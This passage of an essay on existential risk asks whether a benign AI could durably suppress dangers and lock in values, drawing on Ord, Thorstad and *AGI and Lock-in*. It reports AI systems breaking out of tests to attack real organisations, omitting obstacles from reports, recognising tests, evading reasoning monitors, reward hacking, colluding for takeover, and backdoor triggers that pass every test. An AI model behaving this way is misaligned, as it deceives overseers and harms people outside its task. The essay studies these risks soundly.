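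Even the eradication of smallpox is not entirely secure. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the virus. In 2017, Canadian researchers announced that they had assembled the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA, so new technology could bring back the danger in another form. Most people now have no immunity to smallpox, because countries ended routine vaccination after eradication.

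Asteroid surveys are similar. Astronomers have found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and calculated whether any of them will hit Earth in the next century or so. If a survey finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth, it can give people enough warning to try to deflect it. Predictions become less reliable further into the future, so astronomers have to keep updating them.

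The gain from permanently ending every natural danger, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases, depends on the total natural risk of extinction. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated this risk in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction is *m*, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − *m*)^200,000. With *m* at one in 14,000, this is less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost certainly wrong. With *m* at one in 87,000, it is about 10%, which makes higher rates unlikely. Using the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*, the three researchers concluded that the annual rate is probably below one in 870,000.

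One objection is that humanity's survival record is biased, because nobody would be here to examine it if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues considered this bias and thought it unlikely to change their bounds much. The bounds also agree with the typical lifespans of mammal species and the known frequency of large impacts and eruptions.

A natural risk of one in 87,000 per year is about 0.11% per century. If total existential risk is 20% per century, removing all natural risk would reduce the total by at most about one part in 170. At one in 870,000 per year, the reduction would be at most one part in 1,700. The argument doesn't show that the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses is similarly low, because humanity has lived with them for only a few decades or less.

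In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk unevenly among dangers.

| Danger | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe in the next century | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0006% |
| All natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 20% |
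| AI | 1 in 10 | 60% |

These numbers are judgements, and other experts would give very different ones. But if they are roughly right, even permanent nuclear disarmament would directly remove less than 1% of the total risk, although it might make other catastrophes less likely. AI is the only danger in the table whose removal would cut existential risk by more than half. An action that did not deal with AI would have to remove almost all the other risk to be drastic.

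If human-made risk fell to one in a million per century while natural risk stayed at Ord's one in 10,000, natural dangers would make up about 99% of the total. Protection against natural dangers, which hardly matters today, could then become important. An action that lasts for thousands of years might therefore reduce total risk only slightly at first but drastically later.

### Institutions that keep reducing risk

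Dickens suggested that people could get around the problem of temporary measures by building stable institutions to look after future generations, instead of relying on one treaty or law. These institutions would keep reducing risk as circumstances changed. He drew on a paper by Tyler John and William MacAskill about reforming government to give more weight to the distant future. He found the general approach promising, but thought their specific proposals might not reduce existential risk.

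An institution has an advantage over a fixed rule because its staff can respond to dangers its founders never imagined. This deals with much of the worry about technological change, but the institution has to survive, and the early examples are not encouraging. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it lapse in 2006. Hungary appointed an independent parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, but from 2012 the position was only a deputy's post in the general ombudsman's office. Wales, however, has had a commissioner since 2016.

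Even an institution that keeps its name and budget can fail if its staff gradually come to serve other ends, a process known as value drift. If the combined chance of abolition and serious drift is 1% per year, the institution has about a 37% chance of still doing its job after a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after a millennium. The freedom to adapt, which makes an institution more useful than a fixed rule, also makes drift easier. Some writers hope that AI could enforce an institution's founding purpose much more reliably than people can.

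Dickens labelled his essay's overall thesis "Unlikely". He gave a one in three chance that additional work aimed explicitly at long-term risk is more cost-effective than work on short-term risk, and the same chance that institutional reform is the best way to reduce long-term risk.

Whether to focus on this century's risk or on later risk depends on when the danger comes. In an exchange below the essay, Dickens considered a 10% risk this century and a 90% risk over all later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving both periods is then 9%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises that chance to 9.1%, while cutting the later risk by a tenth raises it to 17.1%. If the risk is instead one in six in each period, as a commenter had suggested based on Ord's estimates, the two cuts raise the chance of survival equally. Dickens accepted that working on this century's risk would almost certainly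 be more cost-effective in that case, and he didn't think his own 10% and 90% figures were very likely.

Another commenter suggested that each generation should reduce the risks that only it can influence and leave the rest to its successors. Humanity could then stay safe for a long time without any one institution or measure lasting long. But every generation would have to do its part, and a single failure could be irreversible.

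### How much weight the generalisation can bear

The 50-year limit is the weaker part of Muñoz Morán's hypothesis. It rests on his judgement and on analogies with ordinary politics, but the best data on ordinary politics suggest that many decisions still matter after a century. His claim that actions are rarely both drastic and durable is more convincing, mainly because few actions could be drastic. Most measures address one danger, and most dangers account for only a small part of total existential risk.

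Neither of his reasons applies to every possible action. A change that maintains itself without continued public support is hard to undo through politics, and if the first to act settles the outcome for everyone, it matters little that somebody else might have acted later. Such a change would still have to remove most of the existing danger, including danger from technologies that nobody has invented yet. No past law, treaty or public-health campaign has come close to doing this, but a general rule about such measures is weak evidence about an event that would transform the conditions in which they operate.

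## How a benign AI could keep existential risk low

Benign AI might reduce existential risk both drastically and durably. The case for this has four premises: people can build highly capable AI, they can make it benign, it would then have the means to suppress the other large dangers, and it would go on suppressing them. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

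A benign AI would first have to be able to lower existential risk. Whether it would then keep protecting humanity for thousands or millions of years depends on whether its values could stay the same and whether rivals could overthrow it.

### Why the time of perils may depend on AI

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) looked for reasons to believe the time of perils hypothesis. One comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people value extra consumption less and have more to lose as they get richer, so they spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objected that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists worry most about dangers from new technology. He also doubted that settling nearby planets would lower risk quickly enough.

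Thorstad set aside the argument that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would permanently reduce existential risk. When he presented the paper online, a reader replied that AI was by far the largest of the risks that settlement would do little about. The reader added that an AI capable of killing people on other planets could also greatly reduce existential risk if it had the right goals. Thorstad answered that he wanted to leave AI out because those debates would take much longer to resolve, but he agreed that much of the case for astronomical value might end up depending on views about AI.

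An AI able to destroy humanity everywhere would also be unusually able to protect it. But protecting humanity is harder than destroying it, because a benign AI would have to stop every attempt. Suppose somebody makes one serious attempt a year. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk per century could be no higher than about 7 in 100,000, so the AI could fail to stop no more than about seven attempts in ten million.

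### Building capable AI and making it benign

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), base their argument on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They do not assume superintelligence and think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. Anyone who fears an AI takeover already accepts a similar premise, since an AI too weak to protect humanity would probably also be too weak to overpower it.

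It is much less certain that anyone could make such an AI benign. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intended. Alignment is necessary for the plan but doesn't guarantee a benign AI, because the designers may want something terrible.

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that nobody has solved the alignment problem, but gives several reasons why AI could eventually be more reliable than people. Designers might give it a single goal, whereas people also want status, sex and their own survival. Designers could also test it in many simulated crises, and perhaps read its internal computations to predict what it would do. Finnveden and his colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution, but they do not estimate how likely people are to find one in time. A failed attempt at benign AI could itself cause an existential catastrophe, because humanity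 could be permanently disempowered if people keep building more capable systems without a solution.

Events in 2026 show that developers cannot yet make their most capable models behave reliably. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* alongside six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Later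 that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its own assessment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The safety company Gray Swan compared how often leading models reward hack, which means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this least often, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it most often of the models named in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, at 62.8%.

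The gap between those two scores suggests developers can do a lot to reduce this kind of misbehaviour. But a good score is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. *AGI and Lock-in* relies heavily on testing, and argues that testers at least as capable as the AI would know how it might recognise a test and could remove the clues. Today's developers evidently cannot always do that. Their failures don't show that alignment is impossible. People could recover from these failures because the models had little power, but they might not recover from a similar failure in an AI that controlled humanity's defences.

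### What a benign AI could do about each danger

Pablo's *Duration of the time of perils* quotes seven reasons Shulman gave for expecting existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Only two involve AI as a guardian. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. The others mostly concern wealth and better technology, such as small supply chains that can regrow after a disaster. A benign AI might do much of its good by helping people develop such technology sooner, and people could keep using it even if the AI later stopped working. Shulman's list is short, though, and includes no estimates of how much risk each development would remove.

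#### Hostile AI

AI accounts for about 60% of existential risk by Ord's estimates, so a benign AI that ended only this danger would still drastically reduce the total. It could look for people training dangerous systems, repair software weaknesses before attackers found them, and monitor other AIs.

One commenter on Thorstad's work saw hostile AI as largely a one-off risk. If the first superhuman AI doesn't kill everyone, it is harder to see how a later one could, because the first would have similar ability and a head start. This is plausible if attack and defence are about equally difficult. But if a small system can do damage that a large one cannot prevent, a head start may not help much.

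The guardian AI would also have to keep up with advances in AI. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an aligned AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, or why. The guardian's owners might therefore have to keep it at the frontier of the technology, possibly by banning anything more advanced.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman described another way this protection could fail. Many safety plans rely on one AI to police others, but if training has made all of them want to take over, they may cooperate instead. Copies of one model would be especially likely to share such a flaw. Adding more AI guards therefore helps only if they differ enough not to share it.

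#### Engineered pandemics

Shulman expects cheap and widespread detection, barriers and sterilisation to make civilisation immune to biological threats. An AI could search air and sewage for unfamiliar genetic sequences, check orders for synthetic DNA, and design vaccines quickly. It could prevent extinction without stopping every outbreak, as long as it kept enough people uninfected to rebuild.

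Thorstad's most difficult case is a virus that infects everyone silently and becomes deadly only later. Doctors would miss it if they waited for patients to fall ill. Genetic monitoring might find it much earlier, because the virus has to multiply to spread. But the monitoring would have to be in place beforehand, including in countries that don't want it, and someone might release several pathogens at once to overwhelm the response.

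Capable AI could also help the attackers. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. An AI with no hostile aims of its own could still help cause a catastrophe by obeying the wrong person. A benign AI would have to refuse such requests every time, even when someone split the work into steps that each looked harmless.

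#### Nuclear war

An AI could check warnings of an attack and monitor compliance with treaties, but governments also need a reason to keep their promises. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rival governments could jointly design an AI to represent a compromise between them, and give it enough military power to enforce the agreement. They would then not have to trust each other's future leaders. New START had no such enforcer, and nobody could make Russia return after it suspended its participation in 2023.

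Such an enforcer would be hard to put in place. Each government would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalty to the other, and both would have to give up weapons they regard as their ultimate protection. A country that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before the AI was ready.

If the AI failed to prevent a war, it might still help people survive it. After a large nuclear war, smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Shulman thinks advanced technology would protect neutral countries from this nuclear winter, presumably by letting them produce food without normal harvests. Ending nuclear war might save billions of lives, though it would hardly change *f* on Ord's estimates.

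#### Natural events

Asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions are probably the easiest dangers to deal with. A well-equipped civilisation could detect and deflect asteroids, and store enough food and energy to survive the dark years after either kind of disaster.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI civilisation would survive such events because it could use nuclear power or stored energy, and that biological pandemics could not harm it. But the AI's resilience is not evidence that humanity's extinction risk is low. People would still need food and protection from infection, so an AI institution could survive a disaster intact even if everyone it existed to protect died.

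Over much longer periods, the Sun becomes the main natural danger. Complex life on Earth is likely to die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. A guardian that lasted that long would have to help people leave Earth or find a way to protect it.

#### Technologies not yet invented

New technology could create dangers nobody has thought of, perhaps including a weapon that a small group could build cheaply and use to kill everyone. A benign AI might foresee some of these dangers and develop defences before the weapons existed. It could also stop people from building the weapons, but it would have to recognise a dangerous project without having seen one like it. If it sped up research in general, it could also make the dangers arrive sooner.

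*AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme form of policing in which a loyal AI watches every person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy, so universal surveillance would need much cheaper computing. Watching only a million people with dangerous skills would cost about $90 billion a year, but it would miss anyone whose skills did not yet look dangerous.

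A powerful enough institution could avoid the problem by halting technological progress, but a permanent halt might prevent people from ever leaving Earth and waste most of humanity's potential. Continued progress might eventually end the danger, because no new weapon would surprise people once they had invented all the major technologies, a state *AGI and Lock-in* calls technological maturity.

#### Failures that affect several dangers

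The danger the AI handles worst largely determines how low the total risk can go. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human activities at one in 30 over the next century. If a benign AI removed every other danger but only halved that one, the total would fall by about 90%, from one in six to one in 60. That reduction would be drastic, but if the risk stayed at one in 60 per century, humanity would have only an even chance of surviving for about 4,100 years.

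Several layers of defence could do much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers, each of which misses one attempt in a hundred. Only one attempt in a million then succeeds, and with one attempt a year, the risk is about one in 10,000 per century. But if the same AI runs all three barriers, and one attempt in a thousand exploits a flaw that disables them together, the risk is almost 10% per century, however good each barrier is by itself.

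A single AI that protects humanity from everything is therefore a worse design than it first appears. Separate systems, built in different ways and used alongside some defences that need no AI, would be less likely to all fail at once. They would also be harder to coordinate, and an attacker might be able to turn one against another.

### Three arrangements

The case for benign AI is often confusing because people use it for arrangements that differ greatly in how much they make permanent.

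#### A benign AI that fixes nothing

The AI could protect people without knowing the final truth about morality or making any rule or value permanent. It would look for threats and help run defences, but people could change its goals or replace it through whatever lawful process they had. To be benign, it would have to accept proper changes and refuse improper ones, such as an order from a general to help overthrow the government.

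The obvious weakness is that people might remove the safeguards. Suppose they do so in one century out of every hundred, at random, and that risk is 20% in those centuries and negligible in the others. Average risk is then 0.2% per century, a hundredth of what it would be without the AI, and humanity has an even chance of lasting about 35,000 years. A benign AI could therefore reduce risk drastically and durably, by modest standards, without locking in any values. But it would fall far short of making humanity safe on cosmic timescales unless people became less likely to remove the safeguards over time.

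A more serious problem is that somebody could use the freedom to change the AI to end that freedom. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shulman discussed how difficult it would be to prevent coups once AI is essential to the military and police. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill co-wrote, describes how a dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to gain another 20, and then acquire AGI that could keep the regime in power indefinitely. An arrangement in which everything can be changed has no permanent protection against this.

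#### A narrow fixed rule

People could instead make one rule permanent and leave everything else open. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of an AI that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. The paper also suggests that it might be good to let an institution change only through a few approved means, such as voting or moral reflection. A rule against permanent dictatorship would serve a similar purpose, since some stability may be needed to stop people from locking in bad values later.

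A narrow rule may be easier to agree on than a complete set of values. One reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. Such a rule also leaves room to correct most moral mistakes.

It still demands a lot of the AI, because the rule has to cover dangers that nobody has invented yet, so someone or something has to interpret it. If the AI reads the rule too narrowly, it could fail to ban a new weapon. If it reads the rule too broadly, it could forbid most research or justify constant surveillance. Even a rule as simple as "humanity must not go extinct" could cause trouble if the AI took it literally, because the AI might forever stop future people from changing their bodies so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*. To be benign, the AI would have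 to understand the rule's purpose and use its power only for that purpose.

#### Full value lock-in

In the most ambitious arrangement, the AI makes a whole set of values permanent and ensures that every powerful actor follows them. This removes the risk that people will vote the safeguards away or that a later ruler will adopt worse values. But the values have to be good enough to govern situations their designers never imagined, for as long as civilisation lasts.

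An AI could prevent human extinction and still cause an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as people have conserved giant pandas. Extinction risk might be close to zero in that world, but the existential catastrophe would already have happened.

### Permanence and the correction of moral error

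*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a permanent order can also do great harm without being an existential catastrophe. In its main example, small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral and cultural diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

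The essay splits the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe (a different use of the letter from Muñoz Morán's *P* for persistence), and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. With *b* for the baseline and *x* for the action, the change in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The part before the plus sign is the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the part after it is the change in how good the surviving future is. If the future would have a value of 100 without the government, and the government adds 1 by preventing extinction but takes away 5 by making the future worse, the net loss is 4. In that case, having the government is the worse choice even though it is safer.

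The result depends on how much risk the government removes. If the risk this century were 20%, the world government would be much better, since 95% of the future's value is worth more than an 80% chance of all of it. The result also depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the 1% risk returned every century unless the government existed, and each century without it had the same value. The government would then be the better choice over any period of ten centuries or more. Lowering existential risk can therefore make the future worse, but permanently ending a recurring danger could be worth a considerable sacrifice.

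Permanence would be less of a drawback if civilisations naturally corrected their moral mistakes. Nick Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to doubt this. An immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or avoid arguments that could change his mind. A society free to revise its values could also revise them for the worse. So leaving an order open to change lets people correct its mistakes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

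The essay suggests two general responses. People could delay lock-in, for example by making major treaties expire unless governments renew them. Or they could improve whatever becomes permanent by encouraging moral reflection beforehand and preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI. An expiry clause protects people from a mistaken rule, but it would be dangerous in a rule meant to prevent catastrophe, because a single failure to renew the rule could end the protection.

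Whether it is worth waiting before locking in values depends on how high existential risk is in the meantime. Suppose people are 90% confident that their values are good enough to lock in, and that locking in bad values would make the future worthless. If existential risk is 20% per century while they wait, another century of reflection cannot be worth it, because even perfect values at the end would give them only an 80% chance of a good future. If a revisable benign AI has already reduced the risk to 0.2% per century, waiting is worthwhile if the extra century raises their confidence to at least about 90.2%. This leaves out the value of the century itself, which is small compared with the rest of a very long future.

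A revisable benign AI could therefore give people time to decide what, if anything, should be permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a gradual version, in which an institution first makes itself stable for a few decades, then extends that period as its members become more confident in their values. But their confidence can grow without their values improving, especially if the people whose values would become permanent also judge whether they have reflected enough.

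## Whether AI could keep values from changing from within for millions of years

A benign AI that protected humanity from every other danger would become the main danger if its goals changed. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a million years under such an AI, the probability of a disastrous change would have to be below about 7 in 100,000 per century. Arepo was highly sceptical that AI could keep arbitrary values fixed for that long.

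*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his colleagues, makes the fullest case that AI could keep values from changing for that long. It makes three claims about a world that has AGI. First, people could store detailed values indefinitely without losing any information. Second, they could build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, perhaps trillions. The first two claims concern change from within, while the third mostly concerns rivals and disasters.

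All three are about what people could do if they tried. The paper only briefly discusses whether anyone would want to, and it acknowledges that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal they could never change.

Finnveden and his colleagues consider the case for exact storage of values solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep acting on the stored values, because they know of no convincing objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could give up economic growth and new technology and so encounter little that might change its values. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments justify giving this a probability of at least 20%.

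### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves values poorly. People can still read the Bible, but they can't ask its writers what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes storing whole minds, such as a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a particular person's brain) or an AI that had discussed difficult cases at length with the institution's founders. Future officials could then ask new questions of a mind that understood what the founders wanted.

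A mind stored on a computer is a long string of bits, and a bit occasionally flips from 0 to 1 or back, for example when a cosmic ray hits a memory chip. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and regularly reset them all to match the majority.

In an online comment about the paper, Finnveden estimated how well this would work. He started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. At that rate, an unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. With five copies of each bit and a majority vote every day, an error becomes permanent only if at least three copies flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability is about

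10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³² per bit per day.

A trillion years is about 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days. For 10¹⁵ bits, the expected number of permanent errors over that time is therefore

3.4 × 10⁻³² × 3.65 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.012.

That much storage, 125 terabytes, could hold about 60 AI models, each with a trillion 16-bit parameters. The same calculation for other numbers of copies gives these results.

| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in a billion years | Expected errors in a trillion years |
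|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250,000 | 250 million |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 7 | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ | Less than 10⁻¹² |

Two more copies reduce the errors by a factor of billions. Frequent voting matters too, because flipped bits accumulate between votes. If the five copies voted once a year instead of once a day, the expected number of errors over a trillion years would rise from 0.01 to about 1,600. A similar method protects calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses the most common answer.

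#### What the calculation leaves out

These figures assume that copies fail independently. But an earthquake or fire can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also need copies in different places. Suppose it has five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and staff replace a lost copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵. Over a trillion years, the chance of at least one total loss is 31%, but with seven sites it falls to less than one in a million. Keeping five copies of each bit at five sites takes 25 times the storage. The institution could easily do this for a few crucial files, though it would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data.

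Extra copies do not help against a failure that affects all of them at once. The program that counts the votes might have a design flaw, an engineer might install a faulty update everywhere, or someone with access to every site might sabotage them all. To keep the chance of such a failure below 1%, its annual probability would have to be less than one in 100 million over a million years, or one in 100 trillion over a trillion years. Nobody could confirm such low probabilities by testing. The scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace old hardware.

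Exact storage is the strongest part of the case that AI could keep values from changing, because engineers already understand random errors and can make them extremely rare with few extra resources. Getting an AI to act on the values it has stored is harder.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a global hegemon could use AGI to make a constitution permanent. The hegemon would align an AGI to enforce the constitution, then put that AGI in charge of the country, or build all military and police robots to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. The hegemon would keep copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many places. As working AIs learned and changed, the hegemon could reload the original to check that their goals had not changed.

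Reloading the original prevents small changes from accumulating. Suppose each generation of AI moves the interpretation of the constitution by one unit in a random direction, and the interpretation becomes dangerous once it is 100 units from what the founders meant. If every generation learns only from the previous one, the typical distance after 10,000 generations is 100 units, because random steps partly cancel and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every generation learns from the original, the distance stays at about one unit.

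Human institutions cannot be restored from a saved original. Their founders die, and nobody can fully control what their successors will value. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Removing death alone might therefore do little to keep values from changing, since rulers also lose power in other ways.

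Forethought's essay describes three other ways for values to persist, which need no constitution:

- **Immortality.** If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed successors.** People may be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they build and perhaps of their own children. A dictator would not need to watch citizens who were incapable of wanting to rebel.
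- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot could make his own faith immune to evidence. A preference can also protect itself, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and also to want to go on obeying.

These could lock in values without anyone planning it, for example if social pressure led most people to make their opposition to some view unshakeable. They could also preserve whatever was popular or powerful at the time, so they are poor ways to ensure that a benign AI stays benign.

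### Can the meaning survive along with the words?

The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. The words have not changed, but in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that they forbid executing people for crimes committed before the age of 18, which earlier courts had allowed. An AI with a perfect copy of a text could reinterpret it in the same way.

MacAskill's answer is to consult the original AI, which he compares to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. But the two men disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution let Congress create a national bank. Madison argued that it did not, yet he came to accept a different answer after seeing 25 years of practice, and as president in 1816 he signed the law that created a second national bank. A copy of Madison from 1791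 would have kept giving his first answer forever. Returning to the original therefore prevents drift, but it also discards anything people have since learned about how to apply the institution's rules.

The original would also have to learn about a new situation before judging it, and how others described the situation might influence its answer. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting several copies, informing them in different ways, and having them discuss the question. Some copies could also advise on how to inform the others. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose an option that was not ideal but avoided disaster.

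This answer is reasonable for a benign AI with a narrow purpose. According to the paper, an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction does not have to decide every borderline case as its makers would have, as long as it stops every flagrant violation. An AI that had to preserve an entire moral outlook would face many more cases in which a small difference in interpretation mattered.

### Concepts that no longer fit the world

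The classic theoretical treatment of a related problem is de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If it replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan how to achieve its goal, and he argues that resolving it requires a well-defined procedure.

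For example, many scientists in 1790 thought heat was an invisible fluid called caloric. An AI built then to store as much caloric as possible would later have learned that heat is the motion of particles and that caloric does not exist. It might decide to store thermal energy instead, which is probably what its makers would have wanted. But the original goal does not require this, and the AI could equally conclude that it had nothing left to do.

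A goal of protecting people could have a similar problem. If engineers learn to make digital copies of human minds, the AI will have to decide whether the copies are people. If it decides they are, and someone runs trillions of them, the AI might put their safety far ahead of the safety of everyone with a body.

People's values often survive changes in how they understand the world. Learning that heat is motion did not stop people from wanting to keep warm, because that desire did not depend on a theory of physics. An AI whose goals rested on many connected ideas and examples might be just as robust. But discoveries sometimes change what people value. For instance, evidence that other animals are closely related to humans helped persuade some people to care more about how animals are treated.

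*AGI and Lock-in* describes changes in concepts as an especially difficult source of value drift. An institution could avoid much of this drift by halting technological progress, so that it rarely faced situations its original values didn't cover.

### Learning without drifting

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data exactly and runs its programs correctly, but a correctly running program can still change an AI's goals. If the goals were in a separate file that learning didn't alter, protecting that file would be enough. But human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking that experience can change, and the same may be true of an AGI's values.

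An AI that never learned would avoid this problem, but it would be a poor guardian, because it might not recognise a weapon invented after it was built. So the learning that lets a benign AI keep reducing risk drastically may also make the reduction less durable.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to deal with this. An institution could regularly reset AIs that do routine work to a state it has already tested. Research takes longer and requires an AI to absorb more, so other copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new idea or design. Many AIs with different experiences could also vote on important decisions.

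Voting works well against random drift. If each of eleven AIs has a 10% chance of drifting and they drift independently, the chance that at least six of them drift is about 0.03%. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that they all meet an argument that changes their goals in the same way. The chance that a majority drifts is then slightly more than 1%, and adding more voters barely lowers it.

Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that an institution could more likely than not remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. It could even forbid any reasoning that might change its values, but that would end progress in philosophy, and they hope few institutions would do it. Such a ban could also be hard to enforce without stopping technological progress, since deciding how to use a new invention safely often raises philosophical questions.

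### Checkers that share the flaw

Comparing an AI with the original shows whether it has changed, but not whether the original was flawed. If the original had a hidden flaw, every faithful copy would have it too, and the better the institution was at preventing change, the longer the flaw would last.

Such a flaw might not show up in tests. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses inputs that an AI could recognise but that testers could not produce. One example is the pair of prime factors of a very large number, which anyone can check by multiplying them together but which may be practically impossible to find. An AI that behaved well until it saw those factors would pass every test people could give it.

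The paper's main answer is to examine the AI's internal computations for signs of bad intentions. According to the paper, an institution willing to pay the cost could more likely than not develop highly transparent AGI. The institution could also closely supervise an AI whenever it met a situation that testers had been unable to reproduce. If the evidence that corrupted one AI also corrupted some of the testers, the others could raise the alarm and restore them all to an earlier state, but this would fail if every tester were corrupted.

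A reader of the paper raised a case in which values might change without any AI noticing. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of maximising pleasure, and one of its AIs finds an argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs accept it because they make the same mistake in reasoning. No bit has flipped, and every AI sincerely believes it is following the original goal.

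The reply in that discussion was that the institution could be extremely conservative and let most of its AIs do only narrow jobs. Otherwise, it could try to correct such mistakes by having many different people and AIs review each argument. AIs built in different ways would be less likely to make the same mistake, but also less likely to have exactly the same values, so the institution would have to tolerate some disagreement about its purpose.

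### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in language-model agents, AI systems that generate text and use tools to carry out tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage investments at an imaginary firm. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, emails and news stories pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to change.

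A score of 0 meant no drift compared with a run without such pressure, and 1 was the maximum. When the instructions only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to reduce emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions also called this the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal.

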